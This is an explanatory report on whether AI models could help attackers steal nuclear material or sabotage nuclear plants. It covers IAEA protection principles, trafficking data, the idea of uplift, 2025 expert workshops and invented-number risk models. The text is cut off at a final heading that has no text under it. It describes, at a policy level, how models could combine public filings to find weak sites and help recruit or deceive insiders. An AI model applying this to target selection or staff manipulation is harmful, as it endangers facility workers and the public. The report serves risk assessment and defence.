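# AI misuse and nuclear security: threats, evidence of uplift, and defences

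## What does nuclear security protect, and from whom?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts that involve nuclear or radioactive material, or the facilities that hold it. Governments have done this for decades, mostly with guards, fences, locks and background checks. As general-purpose AI models rapidly improve, governments and the companies that build the models face a new question about whether these systems could help someone steal the material for a nuclear weapon, sabotage a nuclear plant, or acquire a weapon outright. The answer depends on what existing security measures protect, who might try to get past them, and which part of an attack is hardest.

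The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body whose guidance most countries follow, distinguishes nuclear security from nuclear safety by intent. In the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, security concerns criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, while safety concerns accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster was a safety failure. If someone had caused the same release on purpose, it would have been a security failure, even though the harm to people downwind would have been the same.

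IAEA safeguards are different from nuclear security, though the name misleads people. They are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, so the suspect is the state itself. In 2026, for example, IAEA staff found several tonnes of undeclared nuclear material in Syria, took samples and placed it under safeguards, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern*. That step brings the material into the agency's accounting but does not physically protect it.

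The two systems also cover different stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, tracks what states declare. By the count in IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), states held about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, and only about 146 tonnes of it was under international safeguards. The remaining 232 tonnes still needs protection from thieves; what it lacks is an international inspector checking that its owners keep their promise not to use it for military purposes. (AI developers speak of safeguards too, meaning the refusal training, filters and account controls that stop people misusing a model. The phrase "model safeguards" avoids the confusion.)

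### Theft, sabotage and radiological attack

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, held a series of workshops with nuclear security experts and AI companies. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that the nuclear experts repeatedly identified two outcomes as the worst: theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device, and facility sabotage that severely harms people and the environment.

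Theft is most serious when it involves Category I material, which must be protected most strictly under the international convention on physical protection because it is the most directly usable in a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives the thresholds for unirradiated material as 2 kg of plutonium, 2 kg of uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 contained in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and above 20% the product counts as highly enriched uranium.

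Those amounts are tiny compared with the world's stocks. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, with 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Much of this material is in weapons or available for them. The plutonium alone is 285,000 times the Category I threshold, so a loss too small to show up in a rounded national inventory figure can still be a theft of the most serious class.

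Sabotage, unlike theft, does not require removing anything from the site. The attacker needs to reach, in person or through computers, the systems that prevent a large release of radiation. Hackers have broken into nuclear operators' networks before, but access to an office network does not by itself give access to those systems. States try to prevent sabotage that would cause what the IAEA calls "unacceptable radiological consequences", and each state sets that level for itself. Case Lackner and Kara say that it generally means harm to people beyond the site perimeter. A release on that scale would not destroy a city as a nuclear explosion could, but it could force people from their homes for a very long time. The radiation effects of Chernobyl are still significant nearly forty years later.

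A radiological attack, the deliberate exposure of people or places to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is the easiest of these to attempt. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources every day, and the IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material are made each year for peaceful purposes (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). The harm would usually be far smaller than from a nuclear device or a major release, and much of it would come from contamination, clean-up costs and fear. Case Lackner and Kara excluded facilities with high-activity sources to keep their project manageable. That choice is defensible because a nuclear explosion would do far more harm than a stolen medical source could, but it leaves the easiest kind of attack outside the main expert study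 of AI and nuclear security.

### The people who might do it

Most people who traffic in radioactive material want money. Groups that set out to build a nuclear device are much rarer, and the two best known are al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Unlike ordinary criminals, terrorist groups are willing to cause mass harm, but they do not necessarily have the skills or access to do so.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a facility, its material or its information who could use that access to commit or help a malicious act. Insiders have been involved in past thefts of nuclear material. A guard or technician does not have to break through the outer fence and may already know what is behind it. A thief or terrorist group that recruits an insider can therefore need much less planning and force.

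States own or regulate nearly all the material, can divert it to weapons, and in wartime can attack each other's plants. Vindobona reports that in August 2026 a drone exploded at a bus stop for workers at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy, and killed at least one person. No plant's guard force can defeat an army, and states generally leave defence against one to their own military and diplomats. The rest of this section describes protection against smaller attackers.

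### How protection works

Each state is responsible for the security of its own material. The main international text is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which specialists still call INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. Earlier versions were the IAEA's primary publication on the subject for nearly thirty years, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. In 2006 the agency began a broader Nuclear Security Series, which now has more than 40 publications. These publications are not binding by themselves. An Australian government paper, *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, explains that the recommendations become legally binding where a bilateral supply agreement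 requires them. Separate treaties add some duties, but the quality of protection still varies from country to country.

One principle that runs through the guidance is the graded approach, which matches the strength of protection to the consequences of a successful attack. A store of Category I material therefore gets far more protection than a warehouse of natural uranium. In the IAEA recommendations, which the workshop text *A State's Physical Protection Regime* reproduces, Category I material belongs in an "inner area", a zone with additional protection inside a protected area.

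Defence in depth means several independent layers, each of which an attacker must overcome. To take invented numbers, if an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. If one person holds the keys to two of the layers, or one power failure disables both, those two effectively count as one, and the chance rises to one in a hundred. Insiders are dangerous largely for this reason, as is any information that shows which layers share a weakness.

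The state sets how strong the layers should be through a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. It can cover their likely numbers, equipment, skills and inside help. Facilities can then test themselves with force-on-force exercises, in which trained staff play the attackers and simulate an assault consistent with that description. A design basis threat is only as good as its assumptions about what a given attacker can do. If a small, unskilled group could suddenly plan like a large, skilled one, the exercises would no longer match the attackers that guards might face.

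Protection at a nuclear site consists of detection, delay and response. Cameras, sensors and network monitoring detect an intrusion. Barriers, restricted areas and the isolation of critical control systems from outside networks slow it down, and armed guards or police respond. These measures only work in combination, because after the first alarm, the barriers have to delay intruders for longer than responders take to arrive.

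Nuclear security relies partly on secrecy, as well as on physical barriers and armed guards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that operators restrict information about facility layouts, transport schedules and security systems to make it harder for a would-be attacker to choose a target or plan an attack.

### The argument that material is the bottleneck

Much of the debate about AI and nuclear terrorism relies on an argument that predates AI. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier (2006) asked whether a terrorist group could make a crude nuclear device and concluded that getting the material is the most difficult part. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not exist in nature in noticeable quantities, and producing either requires an enormous industrial effort. Bunn and Wier cite a US Defense Department estimate that producing the material accounts for 90% of the difficulty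 of making a nuclear weapon. According to the same document, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent more than 90% of its budget on producing the material.

A non-state group would therefore have to obtain material that a state had already made. A government could hand it over deliberately, but Bunn and Wier think this is unlikely because the victim might trace the material back and retaliate. They see more danger in a government failing to protect its stockpile from theft. If a sophisticated group did get enough material, they write, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that the group could not use it.

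Sceptics had pointed out that Iraq failed to get a bomb despite having far more money and expertise than any terrorist cell. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions on producing nuclear material, a step that terrorists with stolen material would skip, and that a state wants a safe and reliable weapon for a missile or an aircraft, while a terrorist might settle for something crude. The first point seems right, but the second is harder to check because it rests on technical studies, many of them by governments, and no group has ever tested it. Those studies show what competent people can work out when they have time and money and are not being hunted by the police.

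The record of real groups is less alarming than the studies. Bunn and Wier themselves say that the limited evidence on al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo gives no sign that either had assembled the capabilities it needed. Al Qaeda reportedly decided that trying to make nerve gas with its own expertise had wasted effort and money. Bunn later told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that a bomb project would take a well-organised group that had technical skills in several fields and could stay focused over a substantial period. *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, a Stanford University commentary, goes further, arguing that fear of nuclear terrorism has overwhelmed realistic consideration of the threat. It grants, however, that a lack of evidence does not show that the threat is absent.

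The security analyst Michael Levi, in a study that the Arms Control Association reviewed, points out that terrorists must complete every step of a nuclear plot, while a defence needs to stop them at only one. This is compatible with Bunn and Wier's conclusion, which is about what could happen if a capable group had stolen material. A person can accept that such a group would be terrifying and still think it very improbable that any group will have both the capability and the material.

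Some of the paper's facts are out of date. In 2006 it put world stocks at more than 2,300 tons, held in hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries, with security that ranged from "excellent to appalling". IPFM's current figure is about a fifth lower, though the two estimates come from different groups and may not count the same things. The lower total does not affect the core of the argument, since 1,810 tonnes is still an immense amount to guard. But the argument assumes that the attacker is a non-state group. A state can build the plant to make its own material, which changes the relative importance of knowledge and material.

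This argument is mostly reassuring about AI. A model that explained weapons physics to a terrorist would help with a step that comes after the hardest one, obtaining the material, and Bunn and Wier thought the public literature already provided much of the help needed for that step. But al Qaeda's failure with nerve gas shows that a lack of expertise does hold real groups back, even if it is not the tightest constraint. Stealing material also requires knowledge of where it is, who guards it, and how, so material and knowledge are not entirely separate obstacles.

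### What the trafficking record shows

The best public evidence on how often nuclear and radioactive material leaves authorised control comes from the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, which dates from 1995. States report thefts, losses, illegal sales, unauthorised disposal and scams in which the seller's material is harmless. They reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of these, nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent is undetermined for 24%. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material, which includes natural uranium and thorium as well as plutonium.

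Most of the thefts involve low-hazard material. A breakdown of the 2024 data by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that 18 of the 20 thefts involved industrial sources in the two lowest hazard categories, which are unlikely to endanger anybody. The other two sources were more dangerous, but had been recovered by the time of the report. Some thieves may want only the container, for its scrap value. Of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55% happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. In more than 59% of the transport cases, the stolen material is still missing, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

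Seizures of potentially weapon-usable material have usually involved grams, which is reassuringly little compared with the Category I thresholds. A few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. Traffickers are mostly opportunists looking for a buyer, and the IAEA fact sheet describes them as short of both resources and technical proficiency. In Georgia, for example, the national security service arrested a man who allegedly planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000, according to a Reuters story carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Задържаха мъж, опитал да продаде уран на друг за 700 000 долара*). Uranium-238 is the common isotope of uranium, and ordinarily nobody can make a bomb from it alone. An AI model might make up for a trafficker's lack of technical proficiency, but it would not have given this man better uranium.

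States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up 60% from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late. The average since 2007 is about 180 a year. IAEA (2025) linked only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 to likely trafficking or malicious use.

These records cover only incidents that states noticed and chose to report. Border controls are uneven, and only 34 of the 145 participating states filed any reports in 2025. The number of successful sales is unknown. A few grams seized by police may be all the seller had or a sample from a larger stock, and undiscovered thefts do not appear in the records. Because the records concern material that has gone out of regulatory control, they offer little help in judging the risk of sabotage, where the material stays in place. They support the view that there is no visible working market in weapons-usable material,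 but they cannot establish that none of this material is missing.

### Frontier models and uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current state of the art. Such models answer questions, analyse documents and images, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a year or two, and experts will then associate the risks of "frontier AI" with its successors.

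Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with what they could achieve with the other tools available to them. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

The second term is the baseline, and most disagreements about AI misuse are about what belongs in it. A model that recites a paragraph from a physics textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the text sounds dangerous, because the same paragraph was already available in a library or through a search engine. Testing a model without a comparison group measures only the first term. The size of the uplift can also be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 2% chance of producing a workable plan using internet search and a 3% chance with a model added. The uplift can accurately be described as one percentage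 point or as a 50% increase.

The baseline also rises over time. Case Lackner and Kara report that some experts at the 2025 workshops doubted how much the newest models add, since earlier tools could already sift large amounts of data. That is a fair point about any single release, but comparing each model only with last year's can hide a trend, because every step may look small while the total gain over a person with a search engine keeps growing. Security planners have to stop the attacker whichever software version helped, so the search-engine baseline is often more useful to them.

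An AI model cannot climb a fence or carry plutonium out of a building, and Case Lackner and Kara expect that an attack on the highest-risk facilities would still need physical access. But the barriers at these facilities work partly because attackers lack information about them, and AI models are best at finding, combining and explaining information. This raises the question of how far these models could weaken a system built on physical barriers.

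## Which parts of an attack could AI make easier?

Nuclear security experts and AI developers discussed this question in 2025, in workshops that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) ran with the Frontier Model Forum. According to VCDNP, the programme consisted of two virtual meetings, in July and October, and consultations with experts from both fields. On 2 December the two organisations added a half-day meeting and a panel with speakers from the Forum, the IAEA, INTERPOL and the Austrian Institute of Technology. Both were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The main public accounts of the work are a December report by Case Lackner and Kara and the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026).

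The Forum, whose members build the models in question, paid for the workshops. In mid-2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. They fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. Kara, who co-wrote the report, spoke on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager.

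Case Lackner and Kara describe their research as independent and the views as their own, but their conclusion that the burden of dealing with the risk will fall disproportionately on the nuclear side is convenient for companies that would otherwise carry more of it. The Forum similarly suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. Both positions have decent arguments that don't depend on who paid, but they deserve the same scrutiny as any manufacturer's account of its own product.

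The organisers considered only theft of Category I material and sabotage with unacceptable radiological consequences. They left out weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear plants themselves install. They also left out the design of nuclear devices, because developers can make little progress on it without nuclear expertise and classified information, and because a non-state group cannot use a design until it has the material. This narrow scope was a sensible way to start a conversation between people who could not share secrets, but it means the results concern only reaching the material or a plant's critical systems, and cannot show whether a model would help someone build a bomb.

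### Target selection, planning and execution

Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases. In target selection, the attacker chooses a facility using information about the material it holds and the systems that run and protect it. In attack planning and skill building, the attacker plans the attack in detail and learns, buys or automates the necessary skills. Execution is the attack itself.

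The Forum's update names three AI capabilities that could in theory weaken nuclear security. The first is combining scattered public information to find possible vulnerabilities. The second is generating and refining complex attack plans, including comparing different scenarios. The third is deception, meaning realistic but false messages or data aimed at a facility's staff. An attacker might also use deception to find and exploit insiders. The Forum calls this list preliminary and says none of these capabilities is specific to the nuclear sector.

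The participants generally agreed that AI would help most with target selection and planning, where an attacker most needs to gather and process information. They thought a model could also help somewhat during execution, for instance by writing code for a cyberattack or falsifying data to mislead staff. But attacking the highest-risk facilities requires physical access, which limits how much a model could help at that stage.

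They also expected AI to improve familiar kinds of attack more than to create new ones. Case Lackner and Kara think a model is most likely to help an attacker choose a suitably weak target, and choose it faster. The Forum calls this an "accelerant". If that is right, sites' existing guards, barriers and alarms are still the right kind of protection, but they may not be strong enough.

### What a model can do with public records

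The experts worried most about aggregation, which means combining many individually harmless pieces of information into something sensitive. For example, a burglar could work out that a house is empty and unwatched by combining separate posts that show the family is on holiday, which street they live on and that their neighbours are away too.

Civil nuclear companies file applications with regulators, commission studies of a site and its environment, and give evidence in court, and much of this material becomes public. The speakers on the December panel thought that the amount of public information sets the nuclear sector apart from other critical infrastructure. Operators and states restrict security plans and known vulnerabilities, but the public can read detailed documents about safety, construction and the environment, partly because people want to know what is being built near their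 homes.

Until recently, the volume of this material offered some protection. Case Lackner and Kara argue that it is too vast, detailed and technical for most human attackers to draw useful conclusions from it without help from a machine. A frontier model can read thousands of pages quickly and explain technical passages to someone who would not have understood them. The Forum similarly argues that openness carried less risk when people often had to ask for such documents and go through them by hand than it does now that the documents are online and software can read them.

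A model might also infer information that nobody has published. Case Lackner and Kara worry that it could fill in redacted details or find unexamined assumptions in a facility's own safety analyses. Documents about another plant of the same design may also reveal a good deal about a facility, so an operator that is careful with its own records can still depend on the discretion of a company in another country.

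At least one regulator already treats aggregation as a reason for secrecy. In *Security documentation on the GE Vernova Hitachi* (2026), the United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) refused to release security information about the BWRX-300, a small reactor design. ONR accepted that the public had a significant interest in understanding the design, but withheld the information partly because adversaries might combine it with other information to identify vulnerabilities. It also cited commercial confidentiality. The security reason would apply to a patient human analyst as well as an AI model, and regulators were worrying about such analysts long before 2025, but AI models allow more people to do an analyst's work.

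### Reasons to doubt the gain

Some workshop experts questioned how much AI adds, since earlier tools could already sift large amounts of data. This objection is strong for finding documents, which search engines do well, but weaker for understanding them. Someone with no engineering training can use a search engine to download a safety analysis in a minute and still have no idea what matters in it.

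If AI mainly helps attackers by improving their understanding, it should help people without expertise most, since a well-funded group could always have hired an engineer. But people without expertise are also the least likely to have the weapons, money, discipline and inside help needed to attack a guarded site, and help with planning does little for attackers who lack these.

Public records also have limits that more reading cannot overcome. Documents go out of date, and a model's guess about a redacted detail may be wrong. Attackers have few safe ways to check, because visiting the site could easily get them noticed. Bunn similarly observes in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that until a group has somebody inside a facility, it will probably know very little about the measures that guard against insiders, because outsiders can hardly see those measures. Defenders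 can use the same models on the same documents, and they know which of the guesses are right.

Bunn also wrote in his article that some research reactors with highly enriched uranium fuel had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence, and that terrorists had shown elsewhere that they could defeat such security. Yet he found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment from outside in what was clearly an attempt to steal weapons or material. Terrorists may not have known about the weak sites, or may have been unable to judge how weak they were, in which case an AI model could supply the missing information. Alternatively, hardly any group may have wanted to try, or the later steps may have held back those that did, in which case better information about targets would have changed little. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right,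 but the answer affects the size of the risk more than most details of what models can do.

Finally, nobody measured anything at the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara report what the participants "generally agreed", without counting who held which view, and they did not compare people planning with and without a model. The experts knew a lot about guarding nuclear sites or building AI models, but the report acknowledges that few people know both subjects well. They were also judging 2025 models. Some of the better evidence may stay private, because the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* commits the Forum to releasing material on this subject only after domain experts have reviewed it. That caution is reasonable, but it makes the claims harder for outsiders to check.

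### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on which stage a model improves. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an attacker has a 0.2 chance of producing a workable plan (including the choice of target), a 0.01 chance of getting access with that plan, and a 0.5 chance of completing the attack after that. Access and completion both belong to the execution phase. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply:

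0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001

The attack has a 0.001 chance of success. If a model doubles the chance of a workable plan from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of success also doubles, to 0.002. If the model made every plan workable, the guards and barriers would still stop 99 out of 100 attackers. The chance of success would then be 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and better planning could not raise it further.

This is the best argument that physical protection limits what AI can do for an attacker, but it depends on the chance of access staying at 0.01 and the number of attempts staying the same. The table shows what happens when either changes.

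| Invented case | Planning | Access | Completion | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Planning twice as good | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect planning | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Planning twice as good, weaker target | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Planning twice as good, more attempts | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.06 |

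The chance of access varies between sites. Bunn argues that the weakest sites and shipments account for most of the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and more likely to succeed there. Case Lackner and Kara expect AI to help attackers choose weak targets. If a model directs the attacker to a site where the chance of access is 0.03, the chance of success rises to 0.006, which is more than perfect planning could achieve at the stronger site. The ceiling of 0.005 therefore applies to only one level of protection, and a model can help an attacker exceed it without making any site easier to enter.

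More attempts matter because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by each one's chance of success. Ten attempts at 0.001 give 0.01 expected successes. Thirty attempts at 0.002 give 0.06, six times as many, although the chance per attempt has only doubled. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since many of the extra attempts would come from people who had been too unskilled to try before. If those twenty attempts each had a chance of 0.0002, and the original ten each had a chance of 0.002, the total would be 0.024. Failed attempts also alert guards and give police suspects to arrest.

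### How attempts enter the risk

The same structure appears in the model that Bunn built in 2006, long before the present generation of AI models existed. He multiplied the chance of acquiring a weapon or material by the chance of turning it into a working device and the chance of delivering it. He then combined the result with the number of attempts:

yearly chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*A*

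*p* is the chance that one attempt leads to a nuclear explosion, and *A* is the expected number of attempts in a year. In one plausible set of values, he assumed two capable groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in any year, so *A* was 0.6. He put the overall chance of acquisition at 0.2, the chance of making a working device at 0.4 and the chance of delivering it at 0.7, so *p* was 0.056. The yearly chance of an attack is then a little over 3%, and the chance over ten years is 29%.

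Bunn invited readers to put in their own numbers. In his example, theft by outsiders is only one of four ways to acquire material, along with theft by insiders, the black market and a gift from a state. Doubling the chance that an outsider theft succeeds raises the ten-year figure from 29% to about 34%, while doubling the number of attempts raises it to about 50%. On these assumptions, a technology that led more groups to try would be more dangerous than one that made outsider theft twice as likely to work.

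These effects could also occur together. Bunn expected that a group's willingness to make an attempt would depend heavily on its own estimate of its chances. An AI model that improved those chances might therefore also lead to more attempts, as might one that only sounded encouraging. An overconfident group would usually fail, but a protection system would still have to stop it.

More recent work on AI risk keeps attempts separate for a similar reason. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. They first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much it would change with an AI model of a given ability. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of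 Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine risk models of this kind for cyberattacks. In seven, the estimated risk was higher with AI. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause. The estimates also did not show AI consistently helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that planning help goes mainly to the incompetent.

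Cyberattacks are a poor guide to the number of nuclear attempts, though. A criminal can send a malicious email to ten thousand companies from a safe country and lose nothing when most of them ignore it. Someone who tries to rob a plutonium store may well get only one attempt. AI may make planning easier, but attackers would still need recruits and weapons, and would still risk years in prison. Any increase in nuclear attempts is likely to be much smaller than in cybercrime, and it would start from a very low base.

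### Can anyone put real numbers on it?

The worked example shows how the stages fit together, but replacing its invented numbers with real ones is much harder, even where there is far more evidence than in the nuclear field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker completes one kind of cyberattack from beginning to end. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages gives 0.084, while evidence about the whole sequence, for an AI system at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives 0.60. The two figures are supposed to describe the same thing, and the paper leaves the roughly sevenfold difference as an open question. One possible reason is that people who judge each stage separately slightly underestimate the attacker's chances at every one, and these errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. A low figure produced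 by multiplying guesses is not, by itself, strong evidence that an attack is unlikely to succeed.

Experts disagree far more about the risk of nuclear terrorism. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found estimates of the yearly chance of an attack that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two, a spread of about nine orders of magnitude. (The upper figure comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, but Bunn lists it as an estimate for a whole decade. Correcting for that would narrow the spread by only about one order of magnitude.) Downes and Hobbs argue that there is too little evidence to give the risk a meaningful probability. For example, Bunn's figures for the black market drew on the experience of two groups, al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which managed to buy the material it needed.

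They also criticise the method. Engineers developed this kind of stage-by-stage analysis for machines, but terrorists change their plans when security improves. When airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of life. Bunn acknowledged that adversaries might respond to better security by increasing their capabilities, although his model does not include this response.

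With AI, this kind of adaptation could lead groups towards nuclear targets or away from them. A group that gets help with planning might decide that a nuclear target is within reach, or it might use the same help for an attack that does not involve getting past armed guards. The Forum believes that physical barriers and mature security reduce AI-related risks in the nuclear field in a way that they do not in biology or cybersecurity. If so, AI could make the alternatives more attractive faster than it makes nuclear theft feasible, and the number of nuclear attempts might fall. No one has shown that this will happen, but a model that assumes a fixed number of attempts excludes the possibility.

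Downes and Hobbs would still use the models to find out where experts disagree and what research would help. On that view, the useful questions about AI are whether help with planning leads attackers to weaker sites and whether it leads more people to try. Researchers can test planning without going near a nuclear site, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does so with people with only a little technical training. Attackers' chance of gaining access is much harder to study because it depends on how real guards and barriers perform against a real plan, and states have good reasons not to publish that information.

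## Could AI make insider threats worse?

An outsider with a perfect plan still has to get past guards and barriers, and the easiest way to do that is with help from someone authorised to be inside. If AI helped attackers recruit or deceive such a person, it would improve their chances at the stage where better planning helps least.

### Why insiders are so hard to stop

The IAEA's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes the insider's advantage to access, authority and knowledge. Fences, searches and identity checks mostly stop people who lack permission to enter, and the insider has permission. Authority lets an insider give instructions that colleagues will follow, and someone who knows the site knows which rules people ignore. An insider can also wait months for a good moment and may never set off an alarm.

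The IAEA distinguishes insiders by what they are willing to do. A passive insider only provides information. An active insider takes part in the act, and may be violent or non-violent, with the non-violent type relying on stealth and stopping short of a confrontation. An insider can also be unwitting, meaning no harm and not realising that an adversary is exploiting them, such as a technician who answers a fraudulent email about a maintenance schedule. AI-written deception would mostly produce unwitting insiders.

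Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan write in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One such insider was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Over several months in 1992 he stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, a little over a quarter of the Category I threshold. Police caught him by chance while looking for other thieves, and he received probation. Luch had not noticed that anything was missing. A facility therefore has to be able to notice small losses, however much it trusts its staff.

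Insiders have also committed sabotage. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant during its construction, set off bombs there for the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC). The bombs hurt nobody, and they released no radiation because the reactors were not yet running, but they delayed the plant by about 18 months. Contractors and construction workers evidently need as much scrutiny as permanent staff. In August 2014 somebody tampered with a turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but it kept the reactor shut until December and cost more than €100 million. Investigators suspected an insider, but years later no court had convicted anyone. The operator responded with more cameras and a rule against working alone in sensitive areas, which make it easier to establish afterwards who did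 what.

None of these cases is known to have involved a stranger who picked out a promising employee and won them over. Smirnov acted on his own, and Wilkinson took plans of the plant to the ANC before it persuaded him to go back. That is a reason to doubt that a shortage of skilled recruiters has limited insider attacks, though not a very strong one, because a recruiter who succeeded quietly would be missing from the public record.

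### Could AI help outsiders recruit staff?

Case Lackner and Kara think a model could run convincing social media campaigns, tailored to people in key roles at a facility, to recruit one of them, but they cite no case of this happening. Some of the information needed for such a campaign may be easy to obtain. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, lists several weaknesses of civil nuclear operators, including breaches of personnel software, staff who leak information for money or revenge, and adversaries who target staff to gain access. A model could sort stolen personnel records much as it sorts regulatory filings.

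Approaching people online at large scale does not require AI, though. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. Any uplift from AI would therefore come mainly from better conversation or lower labour costs.

The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people through conversation comes from politics. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. The models changed opinions, and further training made them considerably more persuasive. But tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. This is mildly reassuring, since tailored approaches are the ones nuclear experts worry about.

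That experiment is weak evidence about nuclear insiders. It may overstate the risk, because a participant gives up nothing by changing their mind about a tax policy, whereas a guard who agrees to help a thief risks prison and has probably been trained in how to report a suspicious approach. The averages can also understate the risk, because a recruiter needs only one angry or indebted person in a workforce of thousands, and average effects are almost no guide to how that person would respond.

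A high volume of messages also carries a cost for the recruiter, because any of the people contacted may report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each employee approached has a 0.001 chance of agreeing and a 0.05 chance of reporting the approach, and that the first report puts the whole site on alert and ends the campaign. If the recruiter keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance that an agreement comes first is:

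0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 0.02

In this formula, the result depends on the ratio of agreements to reports, not on how many messages the recruiter can send. On these assumptions, AI that only made it easier to approach people would bring a result sooner, but about 98 times out of 100 that result would be a report.

| Invented case | Chance of agreeing | Chance of reporting | Chance that an agreement comes first |
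|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |
| AI is twice as persuasive | 0.002 | 0.05 | 4% |
| AI makes approaches less suspicious | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Staff report much more readily | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.5% |

An approach that arouses less suspicion helps the recruiter more here than one that is twice as persuasive, but experiments on persuasion do not usually measure suspicion. The calculation also assumes that a single report protects everybody. If twenty sites did not share their reports, a recruiter could run the same campaign at every one, and the chance of an agreement at one site or more would rise from 2% to about 33%. This is a good reason for operators to share reports of suspicious job offers. In a white paper, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommend such sharing for technical threats, through a national partnership.

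### Could AI help outsiders pose as colleagues or suppliers?

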